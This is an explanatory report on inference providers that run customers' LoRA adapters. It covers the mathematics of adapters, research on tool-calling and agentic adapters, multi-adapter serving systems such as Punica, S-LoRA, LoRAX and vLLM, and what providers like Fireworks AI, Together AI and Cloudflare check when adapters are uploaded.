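# Inference providers that run customers' adapters as a place to control agentic add-ons

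## What is an adapter, and when does it help turn a model into an agent?

An adapter is a small file of extra weights (numbers a model learns in training) that changes how a large language model behaves. To make one, a developer takes a model that somebody else has trained, called the base model, and trains only the extra weights. Several inference providers now run customers' adapters. These companies run models on their own or rented hardware and sell access over the internet.

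Suppose a developer wants a model to search a mailbox, open messages and answer a question from what it finds. She gathers records of such tasks done well, trains an adapter on them on her own machine, and uploads the file to Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools and computing to machine-learning developers. When she uploads it, she has to state which base model she trained it on. She then puts the adapter's address in each request, in the field where a model's name would normally go. According to the company's announcement of the service, *Introducing Serverless LoRA Inference*, its machines attach the adapter to an already loaded base model when the request arrives, and the adapter may come from anywhere, including a third party. She doesn't rent a server, but pays for storing the file and for the text she runs through it, at the same rates as for the standard models.

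The provider holds the customer's adapter file and account, and carries the traffic between the customer's program and the model. The provider, or a government acting through it, might be able to use that position to govern adapters that make models better at acting on their own. That depends partly on what these files are and how much of an agent they contain.

### The arithmetic of a small file

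The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which turn one list of numbers into another as text passes through the model's layers. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix. LoRA leaves the matrix alone and learns a correction to it, built from two thin matrices. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, a paper on running many adapters together, write it as

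$$W' = W + AB$$

Here $W$ is the base model's matrix, with $h$ rows and $d$ columns, and $W'$ is the matrix after adaptation. $A$ has $h$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, so $AB$ has the same shape as $W$. The number $r$ is the rank, and it is far smaller than $h$ or $d$. $A$ reduces an input $x$, which is a row of $h$ numbers, to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those to $d$ numbers. The small rank keeps the adapter file small and also limits how far the adapter can change the matrix.

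Multiplying out gives $xW' = xW + xAB$, so there are two ways to run the adapted model. Merging computes $AB$ once and adds it to $W$, which produces an ordinary model file the same size as the base, with no separate adapter. Keeping the two terms separate lets many customers share a single copy of $W$.

A 7-billion-parameter model might have 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, meaning that each piece of text travels through the layers as a row of 4,096 numbers. Sheng and colleagues note that adapters typically apply to only four matrices per layer, the query, key, value and output projections of the attention mechanism, which carries information between positions in the text. In this model, each of these matrices is 4,096 by 4,096. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries, so the adapter has 65,536 parameters per matrix, 262,144 per layer and 8,388,608 in all. At 16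 bits each, they take up about 17 MB. The base model takes up roughly 13 GB at the same precision ("7 billion" usually rounds up from about 6.7 billion), or nearly 800 times as much.

Adapters for agents can be much bigger than that. *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management* (2025) used rank 64 on all the linear layers of its models, not just the attention matrices, which produced adapters of about 119 million parameters, or about 240 MB at 16 bits. Even so, a full training run for its main 3-billion-parameter model took about four and a half hours on one workstation graphics card. The tool-use adapter in *Voice-Light* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant, is smaller, with 17.43 million parameters, and took 47 minutes to train on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

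None of these files does anything alone. $AB$ is a correction to one particular $W$, and without that $W$ there is nothing to correct.

### Where the agent is

People use "agent" loosely. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the less people intervene or specify its behaviour in advance, the more goal-directed that behaviour is, the more directly it affects the world, and the longer it can pursue a goal. An image classifier has little agency, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday has more.

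Under this definition, a large general-purpose model is not an agent. An adapter is less than a complete model, so it is not an agent either. The scaffold, the program around the model, is what makes the system an agent. In a typical run, the scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. The scaffold reads the call, checks it against any permissions its owner has set, runs the function, and sends back the result with the history so far. The model then produces another call, and the loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches its turn limit.

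In this loop, the model only produces text, and the adapter changes which text it produces. The scaffold handles execution, memory and permissions. The developer with the mailbox may have written her scaffold in an afternoon and run it on a laptop the provider knows nothing about.

An agentic adapter is an adapter trained to make a model better at calling tools and pursuing a task over many steps. The boundary of this category is a bit unclear. In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026), a model that already works as an agent gains skills by switching adapters through a tool call. An adapter like that could matter a lot to what an agent can do, even if it wasn't trained to improve tool use or work on long tasks.

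### What training can put into the weights

The most basic way an adapter can help is by making a model's tool calls more accurate. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on six sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family (anyone can download the weights and run them), using three public datasets of tool calls. They counted an answer as correct only if it reproduced every reference call. In all 18 combinations of model size and dataset, the adapted model beat the unadapted one on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. On the xLAM dataset, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 85.6% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and from 78.3% to 88.7% for the largest (32 billion).

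In the same study, the largest model improved only from 28.5% to 32.9% on ToolACE, a harder dataset. Adapters trained on the third dataset, Glaive, lowered models' average score on xLAM from 73.7% with no adapter to 64.8%. So a tool-use adapter can make a model worse at tool use when the calls differ from those in the adapter's training data. The test also scores only the calls themselves, and a model that formats every call correctly can still fail at a job that takes thirty of them.

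Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes closer to such jobs. It gives an agent a command line inside an isolated container and a task in a field such as software engineering or scientific computing, then runs tests on the result. In *Meta-Task*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) trained rank-64 adapters on 3,221 recorded runs by a much larger open model, keeping only runs that had passed their tests and then an automated quality review. Averaged over three evaluation runs, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 4.1% to 31.8%, and Qwen3-14B's from 5.2% to 22.5%. The scaffold, Terminus-2, was the same before and after, so the improvement has to come from the adapters.

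The improvement might still appear only with Terminus-2. However, *ReTerm* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark under four scaffolds, before and after training, and the trained version did better under all four. That result concerns trained weights in general, so it supports the point about adapters only by analogy, though the analogy seems fair.

Some of what the weights learn beyond format looks like persistence. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), from researchers at Apple, trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-32B by letting the model attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that worked. The tasks were in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code, often over dozens of turns. Task completion rose from 39.2% to 71.3%, and from 21.0% to 45.7% on a harder set. The trained model gave up after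 a failed app call about a third as often as before, and it consulted the apps' documentation more. Nobody had added a retry rule to the scaffold, so the persistence came from the weights.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher scores of 86.9% on the ordinary AppWorld tasks and 67.6% on the harder ones, using a 14-billion-parameter model without an elaborate scaffold around it. The paper studies the training recipe rather than adapters, but the result weakens the argument that long tasks need such a scaffold.

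An agent's memory of its task depends on both its weights and its scaffold, and their contributions are hard to separate. Pan and colleagues examined 146 failures of their adapted models and found that 47.3% came after earlier parts of the history had been condensed into a summary, which made the model lose track of what the task required. Better weights might prevent such failures by coping with a poor summary, but so might a scaffold that writes a better one.

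### When the adapter makes the difference

The base model limits what an adapter can do. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) gave a coding model of 7 billion parameters a software issue and told it to act as an agent. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote a tidy report. After training on 500 recorded agent runs, it began as an agent would, by setting out to understand the problem. After 2,000, about a third of its first outputs contained editing or shell commands. But models of that size solve only about 1% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software bugs, so Han measured how well the model predicted recorded runs instead of how many bugs it fixed. An adapter can evidently teach a model to act like an agent well before the model can do the work competently.

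A strong base model doesn't need the adapter's help. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, the large open-weight models GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 52.4% and 52.5% with the same scaffold and no adapter of this kind, while the best adapted model scored 31.8%. The adapters had learned from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's runs. *Voice-Light* is a small example of the same pattern, since its public version runs on a larger stock model and the tool-use adapter remains a released experiment.

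Adapters seem to matter most when the base model is capable enough to do the work but hasn't had much training in doing it step by step. Which models fit that description changes as base models improve. *ReTerm*'s 9-billion-parameter base scored 20.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before any extra training, close to what an older 14-billion-parameter model scored with Pan and colleagues' adapter, though the comparison is rough because the scaffolds differ. Further training still added 14.6 points to the newer model, which suggests that better bases haven't yet made this sort of training pointless.

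Some providers now also train such adapters for customers. Weights & Biases' *Introducing Serverless RL* describes a service in which a customer's agent tries tasks and collects rewards while the provider updates the adapter and automatically loads each saved version into the hosted model. The company claims that a Qwen3 14B model trained this way with reinforcement learning scored 96% accuracy on the company's own email-agent test, against 86% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. More important for governance, a provider of this kind sees the adapter being trained as well as used.

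### What a control point needs

A control point is a place in a supply chain where one party can see, refuse or stop an activity. An inference provider is a control point for agentic adapters only if it can see what the adapters do, it can refuse to run them, and its customers have few ways to bypass it.

Chan and colleagues observe that whoever operates a model generally has access to all of its outputs and, in principle, its inputs, though an operator may choose not to collect or keep the inputs to respect privacy. In the mailbox case, the provider can see the model ask for a search, and can see the results when the scaffold sends them back. The scaffold itself runs on the developer's machine, so the provider can't see whether a person approves each call or what the program does between requests.

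An adapter looks easier to refuse than a merged model, at least mechanically. It arrives as a separate file and the customer calls it by name, so the provider can decline to load it and still serve the base model to everyone, including that customer. If the customer had merged the adapter into the base model first, the provider would have to accept or refuse the whole model.

A customer can get around controls on adapters in two ways. She can take the same small adapter file and open-weight base model to another company, or run them on her own hardware. Or she can drop the adapter and use a stronger base model, which would work better anyway, judging by the Terminal-Bench figures. Rules about adapters would not apply to it.

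A provider may pass one of these tests and fail another. A provider that can see what its customers run but can't refuse them still produces records that somebody else can act on. Without that visibility, a provider that can refuse customers has to wait for a complaint. If customers can leave in an afternoon, even a provider with both abilities will mostly stop the people who weren't determined, which may still be useful, depending on who they are.

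## How does one server run thousands of adapters on one model?

The developer with the mailbox shares a server that is already running the base model for other customers, many of whom have their own adapters. The server has to find her adapter, apply it only to her text, and keep responses quick for everyone. How it does this determines which files the provider has to hold and which records it gets with almost no extra work.

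### One request, step by step

A customer's program sends a prompt and the name of an adapter. In vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, the name goes in the request's "model" field, according to the documentation page *LoRA Adapters*. Other engines use slightly different formats. Anyscale's guide to the serving library Ray Serve LLM, *Deploy multi-LoRA adapters on LLMs*, joins the base model's name and the adapter's name with a colon. In both vLLM and Ray Serve LLM, a request that names only the base model is answered by that model without an adapter.

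The server then looks for the adapter's files, which are normally a file of weights and a short configuration file that gives the rank and lists the matrices the adapter changes. The weights may already be in the memory of the GPU, the processor that runs the model, because somebody recently used the same adapter. If not, the server looks for them in its main memory, then perhaps on its disk or in cloud storage, and copies them to the GPU.

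Adapters are quick to copy because their files are small. In the paper on *Punica*, an early system for serving many adapters at once, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) reported that copying a whole adapter from main memory to the GPU took about 2 milliseconds. Their GPU needed about 30 milliseconds to produce the next token (a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word) for all the requests it was handling. The copy could therefore finish while the GPU worked on other requests, and the new request could join them at the next step.

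The GPU first processes the developer's whole prompt in one pass, called prefill. It then produces the response one token at a time, called decoding. At each matrix that the adapters change, it does two calculations. If $x_i$ is the row of numbers for request $i$, and that request named adapter $k$, the result is

$$y_i = x_iW + x_iA_kB_k$$

The first term uses the same $W$ for every customer, so the GPU stacks all the rows and multiplies them by $W$ in one operation. The second term differs by adapter but takes little computation. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the earlier example, $x_iW$ takes about 16.8 million multiplications per token, and $x_iA_kB_k$ at rank 8 takes 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

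The server sends the tokens back as it generates them. When the response is complete, her request leaves the batch (the group of requests that the GPU handles together) and another takes its place. The adapter stays in memory until the server needs the space for something else. If the response was a tool call, the request that returns the result specifies the same adapter, and the process starts again.

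### Why sharing the base model saves so much

During decoding, a GPU is limited mainly by how fast it can read the model's weights from memory. Once it has read the weights for one request, it can use its spare arithmetic capacity to apply them to other requests without reading them again. Chen and colleagues found that going from one request to 32 raised the time per decoding step from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, and from 17 to 34 for longer ones.

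Before systems like Punica, only requests for exactly the same model could get that saving. A hundred customers with different adapters would each have needed a separate batch, even though their models were at least 99% identical. Punica's main contribution was a kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) that handles the second term for a mixed batch. It groups the rows by adapter, multiplies each group by its own $A$, then multiplies the results by the matching $B$. Chen and colleagues reported 12 times the throughput of the serving systems of the time, with 2 milliseconds added per token.

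Punica also tries to fill up GPUs by sending each new request to the busiest one that still has room, which lets a provider give up the idle ones. It moves running requests between GPUs by cancelling the request on the first GPU and having the second process the prompt and the partial response again. One response can therefore come from two machines, so a provider that wants a complete record of it should record it at the front end, where requests arrive and responses leave.

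### S-LoRA's single pool of memory

S-LoRA, which Sheng and colleagues built at about the same time, uses modified Punica kernels but focuses on memory. It keeps every adapter in the server's main memory and copies only those the current batch needs to the GPU, so the number of adapters a server can offer depends on the size of its main memory. Two thousand adapters of 17 MB each take up about 34 GB. At 240 MB each, the size of the larger agentic adapters, they would take up 480 GB, which would still fit in the largest machine Sheng and colleagues used.

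GPU memory is tighter. Besides the base model, it has to hold the attention cache (KV cache), which stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows as a response gets longer and is freed when the response ends. Adapters of different sizes are also loaded and removed. If the server gave each cache and adapter its own contiguous block of memory, it would soon have many gaps too small to use.

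S-LoRA avoids this by storing the cache and the adapters in one pool of pages. Each page holds one row of numbers, as long as the model's hidden size (4,096 in the example). The cache and the adapters both consist of such rows, so any free page can hold either. In each layer, the cache stores two rows per token. A rank-8 adapter on four matrices has 64 rows per layer, because each matrix needs 8 rows for $A$ and 8 for $B$. This adapter therefore takes up as much GPU memory as the cache for 32 tokens, or about two sentences of text.

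The drawback of this arrangement is that an adapter's pages can be scattered across memory, and the adapters in one batch can have different ranks. Standard matrix routines need data of one shape in one place, so they would have to pad the smaller adapters with zeros, which wastes computation. Sheng and colleagues wrote kernels that read the scattered pages directly and process each adapter at its own rank. While the GPU works on the current batch, S-LoRA also checks the queue and starts prefetching the adapters that the next batch will need.

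The test used Llama-7B on one 80 GB A100, a data-centre GPU. All the adapters had rank 8. The requests were synthetic, and some adapters received many more than others. One comparison system merged each adapter into its own copy of the model and ran the copies side by side in vLLM, which didn't yet support adapters. The other used Hugging Face PEFT, a library for training and running adapters, and could switch adapters only between batches. The figures are requests completed per second.

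| Adapters | S-LoRA | Merged copies in vLLM | Hugging Face PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | out of memory | not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not tested |

S-LoRA's throughput fell by about 5% when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. The batch size limits how many adapters can be in use at once, however many more are waiting in main memory. When the adapters had a mix of ranks from 8 to 64, the loss was about 10%. Separate copies of the model, each with an adapter merged in, ran out of memory because each copy takes about 13 GB. An 80 GB card can hold six at most, with almost no room left for the cache.

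The comparison slightly overstates S-LoRA's advantage. PEFT is poorly suited to serving, and with Llama-13B and only two adapters, the merged copies handled 3.83 requests per second, compared with S-LoRA's 4.49. The prompts and responses were also short, at 8 to 512 tokens each, while an agent's history can run to many thousands. In a model with Llama-7B's dimensions, the cache for a 10,000-token history takes up about 5 GB, some 300 times as much as the rank-8 adapter, though many newer models store less per token. For a provider serving agents, long histories are likely to fill the GPU's memory well before the adapters do.

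### What current engines do

These results date from 2023, and multi-adapter serving is now an ordinary feature. vLLM supports it directly. SGLang, another open-source engine, uses techniques that its documentation, *LoRA Serving*, credits to S-LoRA and Punica, and by default it allows at most eight different adapters per batch. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the company's Dynamo software can load an adapter while the server is running and send each request to a machine that already holds the adapter it needs.

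Researchers now mostly treat S-LoRA as a baseline to improve on. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system that spreads adapters across a cluster by rank and popularity, and reports up to twice S-LoRA's throughput. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) lists several other successors, including one that starts processing a prompt on the server's CPU while the GPU is still loading the adapter.

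Mixed batches still slow down as the number of adapters grows. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured vLLM with 256 requests in a batch. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a decoding step took 21.91 milliseconds when the requests used 8 different adapters and 48.82 milliseconds when they used 128. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model slowed down by about the same factor. The multiplications take little compute, as the 0.4% figure suggests, but for each adapter vLLM's kernels set aside enough GPU work for the entire batch, even if the adapter has only a few requests. In the paper's example, an adapter serving 10 of the 256 requests needs one block of work and gets sixteen.

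This looks inconsistent with S-LoRA's nearly flat results and with Chen and colleagues' finding that mixing adapters made a negligible difference. I think most of the gap comes from their counting different things.

S-LoRA's test increased the number of available adapters, but only a few could be in a batch together. Punica's batches had at most 32 requests. A provider can therefore store thousands of rarely used adapters at very little cost, but a hundred busy ones will slow the server down.

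When an agent changes adapters partway through a task, as the model in *SLAaaT* does, the server usually has to process the whole history again before it can produce a token. This is because most adapters change the matrices that produce the attention cache, so the new adapter can't use a cache built by the base model or under another adapter. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes the long waits this causes deep in a conversation and tests a modified type of adapter that can reuse the existing cache.

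### LoRAX

Punica and S-LoRA came from universities, while LoRAX (LoRA Exchange) came from Predibase, a company that sold fine-tuning and hosting, and its design reflects the cost of hosting many customized models. Addair and Angus (2023), in *LoRA Exchange (LoRAX)*, calculated that renting a cloud machine to run one customized 7-billion-parameter model around the clock cost about $900 a month. A customer with dozens of such models would pay that for each one, even if people rarely used them.

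LoRAX loads only the base model when it starts. It fetches an adapter the first time a request names it, which added about 200 milliseconds in Predibase's experience. Each adapter has its own queue, so requests for the new adapter wait for it to load while requests for other adapters continue.

As adapters accumulate, LoRAX moves the least recently used ones from the GPU to main memory, then to disk, and finally deletes them from the machine. If a later request is for a deleted adapter, the server downloads it again from storage.

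The server processes requests for different adapters in one batch, using a mask so that each adapter affects only its own requests. Only a limited number of adapters can be active on the GPU at once. After a set time, the server replaces the adapter that has been active longest with the one whose requests have waited longest. The operator can lengthen that time to increase total output or shorten it to reduce waiting.

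Predibase released LoRAX's code in November 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. By then LoRAX had adopted Punica's kernel, with a slower method for batches that mixed adapters of different ranks. Predibase's *LoRAX* (2023) reported that one A10G, a much smaller GPU than the A100, could serve 128 adapters for Llama 2 7B with only a 20% increase in the time per token. Predibase was testing its own product, but its result is in line with the academic ones.

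Nobody seems to maintain LoRAX any more. Rubrik, a data-security company, bought Predibase in 2025 (Techzine, *Rubrik acquires agentic AI platform Predibase*). In November 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects, listed the LoRAX repository as archived, with two commits in the past year and a latest release about two years old. An earlier Ecosyste.ms record shows that it was not archived in mid-May. The code is under the same licence, so anyone can still use it, though vLLM and SGLang now do much the same job.

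### Merging or applying the adapter at run time

A single adapter runs faster when it is merged into the model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of the technique, notes that one merged adapter adds no delay, and that keeping adapters separate has an advantage when there are many.

Sheng and colleagues compared S-LoRA with a version that merged one adapter into the base model, served a batch, and then switched to another adapter when too many requests were waiting for it. On an A10G, merging performed better with one adapter, but its performance fell once there were more than two, because every switch left the GPU partly idle and requests for different adapters could not share a batch.

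Fireworks AI, a commercial inference provider, gives similar advice in its documentation, *Deploying Trained Models*, as of November 2026. It recommends merging for customers with one adapter, and keeping adapters separate for customers who want to test or serve several on the same hardware. With unmerged adapters, the first token often takes 10 to 30% longer to arrive, and the server's maximum throughput under load is lower. The extra multiplication causes only part of the slowdown. Base models often run with speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the large one to check, and deployments with adapters may lack it. According to Fireworks AI, the number of registered adapters has little effect, which fits the distinction between stored and busy adapters.

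Providers often store a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. Fireworks AI doesn't allow separate adapters on these lower-precision deployments, which are the default for many of its base models, so a customer who wants to keep her adapter separate has to choose a 16-bit deployment.

For oversight, who merges the adapter into the model matters more than whether it is merged. When Fireworks AI does the merging, it starts from the customer's separate adapter file, and the resulting deployment serves only that adapter, so the provider can still tell which adapter each request used. If the customer does the merging before uploading, which takes a few lines of Python, the provider receives what looks like any other full model.

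Even then, the provider may be able to recover the adapter. Since $W' = W + AB$, a provider that knows the exact base model can subtract $W$ from $W'$ to get the correction $AB$, apart from rounding errors. A low-rank correction would suggest that somebody had merged an adapter. But the provider would have to check for this deliberately, after identifying the right base model.

### Attribution as a by-product

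With unmerged adapters, the provider already has each adapter's weights in a separate form and a record of which adapter each request named, because the server needs both to compute $x_iA_kB_k$. If the provider keeps that record and the front end identifies the account that sent each request, the provider can count an adapter's requests, list the accounts that use it, or find out when it was last used, without reading any prompts.

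The vLLM engine's list of available models can show each adapter's base model and file location, and NVIDIA provides a command that lists the adapters currently loaded. A provider could use such lists to find every adapter built on a particular base model, if whoever set up the server recorded the base model correctly.

An adapter's name doesn't reliably identify its weights. vLLM can replace an adapter with an updated one under the same name without interrupting service, which is useful in reinforcement learning, where training continually produces new versions. Two requests that name the same adapter an hour apart may therefore have used different weights. The documentation's sample code for loading adapters from Amazon's cloud storage calculates even the adapter's numerical ID from its name. A provider that wanted reliable attribution would need to compute a fingerprint of the file's contents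 each time it loaded an adapter, and record that with the requests. This takes little computation, but it isn't part of the basic design.

The name in a request also doesn't prove that the adapter was applied. Fireworks AI warns that if a customer asks for a configuration that Fireworks hasn't validated for the exact base model, the system may silently fall back to a default that can't load adapters. The customer then gets either a loading error or the base model's behaviour, with no obvious cause.

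Li and colleagues' system would complicate the record further because, to save time, it stops applying an adapter partway through a response and lets the base model finish. On one set of medical questions, dropping the adapter after the first decoding step skipped 92% of the adapter's work during decoding and lowered accuracy by only 0.63 percentage points, though the losses were larger on mathematics problems. If providers adopted this method, a log would correctly name the adapter requested, but the base model would have generated most of the tokens, so an investigator would also want to know when the adapter stopped.

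A provider may no longer have the file for an adapter it has run. LoRAX caches adapters for speed and deletes those nobody is using. If the original is in the customer's own storage, the customer can later change or remove it. A provider that wants to examine an adapter after a complaint therefore needs to have kept a copy.

### Loading adapters while the server runs

vLLM can load a new adapter without restarting, either when it receives a loading command or when a request names an adapter it doesn't have. In the second case, a plug-in searches a local folder or a list of Hugging Face repositories (Hugging Face runs the main public site for sharing models) and loads what it finds. This is close to what a company needs if it wants to run customers' adapters on demand.

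The feature is off by default, and vLLM's documentation warns operators not to use it in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. It also calls remote downloads insecure. An earlier version of the page gave as a reason that users might take part in managing adapters. The concern seems to be server security, and the page doesn't discuss what an adapter might teach a model to do.

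A service that accepts uploads exists to let users manage adapters. A provider that builds one on vLLM has to put its own gate in front of the engine to control who may add an adapter, where its files may come from, and who may use it. The gate would also be a natural place to screen adapters, since every adapter has to pass through it before running.

The engine checks very little. For one class of models, operators can mix adapters stored in two layouts, and vLLM accepts whichever layout the caller declares without inspecting the file. If the declaration is wrong, the adapter loads without an error but produces garbage output.

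vLLM has a command to unload an adapter, but if the plug-in is on, the next request that names the adapter will presumably load it again. To refuse an adapter for good, the provider has to block it at the gate or remove it from the places the plug-in searches. Blocking by name won't stop a customer from uploading the same file under a new name, which is another reason to record fingerprints.

The code for vLLM, SGLang, Punica, S-LoRA and LoRAX is public, and LoRAX was designed to start with a single command. Anyone with a suitable GPU can build the same service as the providers and leave out the gate and the records. Someone with only one adapter doesn't need multi-adapter serving, because they can merge the adapter into the base model and run the result slightly faster in an ordinary engine.

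## Which companies run customers' adapters, and what do they check?

The developer with the mailbox chose Weights & Biases, but she had other options. In late 2026, at least four companies run adapters that customers trained on their own machines, and a fifth, Amazon, runs whole customized models. The service comes in two main forms. On a shared pool, often sold as "serverless", her requests run on the same machines as other customers' requests, and she pays by the token. With a dedicated deployment, the provider reserves GPUs for her and charges for the time they run, even if nobody sends a request.

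### Five offers

Weights & Biases serves adapters from a shared pool. Customers must store their adapter files in a US region of CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, so that the servers can fetch them quickly. The service also tracks each adapter's versions and which one is live, which should help distinguish different files that have had the same name.

Cloudflare, best known for protecting and speeding up websites, applies adapters to base models that it hosts for all its customers. Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters*, updated in August 2026, describes the feature as in open beta and free during the beta. The base models look dated, since customers have to declare that their adapter belongs to the Mistral, Gemma or Llama family, and the guide's examples use Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023. Models that small and old probably can't do much long agentic work with any adapter.

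Fireworks AI mostly sells dedicated deployments for adapters. Customers can load up to 100 adapters onto one deployment, according to its June 2026 help page *Are there extra fees for serving fine-tuned models?*, which listed dedicated hardware as the only option. By December, the company also ran adapters for selected base models on its shared pool, as a preview that customers had to request.

Together AI, which hosts open-weight models and rents out GPUs, accepts adapters from a customer's machine, Hugging Face or cloud storage, and runs them on dedicated hardware. In July 2026 a customer could attach several uploaded adapters to one private deployment, a beta feature that *Serve multiple LoRA adapters on one endpoint* limited to 5 adapters for Qwen models and 16 for the others. By December Together AI described this arrangement only for adapters trained on its own platform. According to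 its instructions, each uploaded adapter was merged into its base model at deployment.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* describes importing models that customers have customized elsewhere and calling them on demand, with no servers to manage. It covers whole models and doesn't mention separate adapters, so a customer would presumably merge her adapter into the base model first, and AWS would receive an ordinary model file. Customers can also connect an imported model to Bedrock's Agents and Guardrails features, which help run an agent and filter its inputs and outputs. AWS might therefore host part of the scaffold, which customers of the other services usually run themselves.

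| Provider | Where adapters run | Adapters trained elsewhere | Limits on rank, size and number | Download of trained adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Dedicated; shared pool for selected base models, on request | Yes | Rank 4 to 64; up to 100 per deployment | Yes |
| Together AI | Dedicated | Yes | 5 or 16 per deployment (July 2026 beta); no rank or size limit stated | Yes, as announced in 2024 |
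| Weights & Biases | Shared pool | Yes | None stated | Not stated |
| Cloudflare | Shared pool | Yes | Rank up to 32; under 300 MB; 100 per account | Not stated |
| AWS | On demand | Whole customized models | None stated | Not stated |

Downloads matter mainly for adapters the provider trained, since a customer who uploaded one usually still has it. Fireworks AI lets customers download both the adapter and the base model.

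Training and serving can also happen at different companies. Thinking Machines sells a training service called Tinker. Fireworks AI, a competitor, describes Tinker as running on a pool of GPUs and charging by the token. Fireworks AI's deployment guide mentions customers loading adapters from Tinker. In that case, the company serving the adapter receives a finished file and has seen none of the training.

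### Checks at upload

Fireworks AI requires a weights file and a configuration file. The configuration must give a rank between 4 and 64 and name the matrices the adapter changes, which must be on an approved list. These rules have barely changed since October 2025, when the required files and range of ranks were the same. Customers may add other fields to the configuration, but the system ignores them, so a line stating that an adapter is for operating a mailbox would have no effect.

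After an adapter is uploaded, Together AI automatically checks that it is compatible with its base model and that its weights are in the safetensors format, which stores numbers and can't carry hidden code. Fireworks AI also accepts an older format that can carry such code. For remote uploads, Together AI fetches files only from Hugging Face and three cloud storage services, and rejects unencrypted web links and bare IP addresses. These are sensible precautions against attacks on the server.

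Weights & Biases requires the adapter to be in the format of Hugging Face's PEFT library and the customer to name its base model. Cloudflare requires exact file names and enforces limits on size and rank, but the customer enters the model family herself and can add a description. In the example in Cloudflare's guide, the adapter is ready to use as soon as both files have uploaded.

These checks all test whether an adapter will load and run. An adapter trained to search a mailbox and one trained to empty it could have the same file names, rank, target matrices and base model, and both would pass. None of the five companies documents any test of an adapter's behaviour at upload. They may run unpublished checks, particularly against abuse.

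The check closest to a behavioural test applies to models that handle images. When a customer deploys one, Fireworks AI runs a sample image through it, and the deployment fails if the image-processing files are missing or inconsistent. The step only checks for broken files, but it shows that a provider can make a model produce output before customers use it and block deployment if the result is bad.

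The numerical limits wouldn't keep agentic adapters out either. Laskar and colleagues' tool-calling adapters had rank 32, which is within both Cloudflare's and Fireworks AI's limits. Pan and colleagues' command-line adapters had rank 64, which is above Cloudflare's limit but within Fireworks AI's. A developer who wanted to use Cloudflare could retrain at rank 32, perhaps with some loss of quality.

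The list of supported base models restricts customers more. All of those adapters were for Qwen3 models, a family Cloudflare doesn't support, so they couldn't run there at any rank. Each provider decides which base models it will apply adapters to, and could drop a model that turned out to be dangerous with the wrong adapter. The lists currently seem to be based on demand and engineering. Together AI's list for July 2026 runs from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is already a fairly capable agent without an adapter.

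A provider that trains an adapter itself can in principle inspect more than one that only runs it, but Fireworks AI has been shifting more of the training work to customers. According to its *Changelog*, the company paused its managed reinforcement fine-tuning service on 1 October 2026 and directed customers to an interface where they write the training loop and the company runs the GPUs. Fireworks AI has also stopped accepting new training datasets. In the newer interface, a customer's program loads the data and converts it into tokens, so the company processes the training batches but has no dataset file to screen.

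### From shared pools to dedicated hardware

In December 2024, Together AI's *Announcing Serverless Multi-LoRA* described a service that did almost exactly what the S-LoRA and Punica papers had made possible. Customers could upload adapters, including ones they had found on Hugging Face, and run hundreds of them on a shared pool of GPUs for the price of the base model. They could test a new adapter without waiting for a GPU to start. The company listed Salesforce, Zomato and The Washington Post among the businesses it worked with.

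Fireworks AI made a similar offer. In its Multi-LoRA announcement, the company claimed it could add or remove an adapter within seconds. In an undated listing on AWS, it advertises switching between up to 100 fine-tuned models "without extra costs".

By mid-2026, according to their documentation, both companies required customers to run adapters on dedicated hardware. If a customer tried to attach an adapter to Together AI's shared pool, the system returned an error. The adapter and the deployment also had to belong to the same account. Many adapters could still share one copy of a base model, but they all belonged to one customer, who paid for the whole machine.

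Neither company gives a reason for the change in these documents. Fireworks AI's shared pool kept its base models but lost the adapters, so one possible cause is that Fireworks AI can't apply separate adapters to models stored in 8 or 4 bits. That can't be the whole explanation, because several of the base models Together AI lists for adapters are 8-bit versions.

Another likely cause is how quickly providers add and remove base models. When a provider removes one from its shared pool, every adapter for it stops working there. Fireworks AI removed Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and several other models from its pool in May 2026. It removed more in August, September and November.

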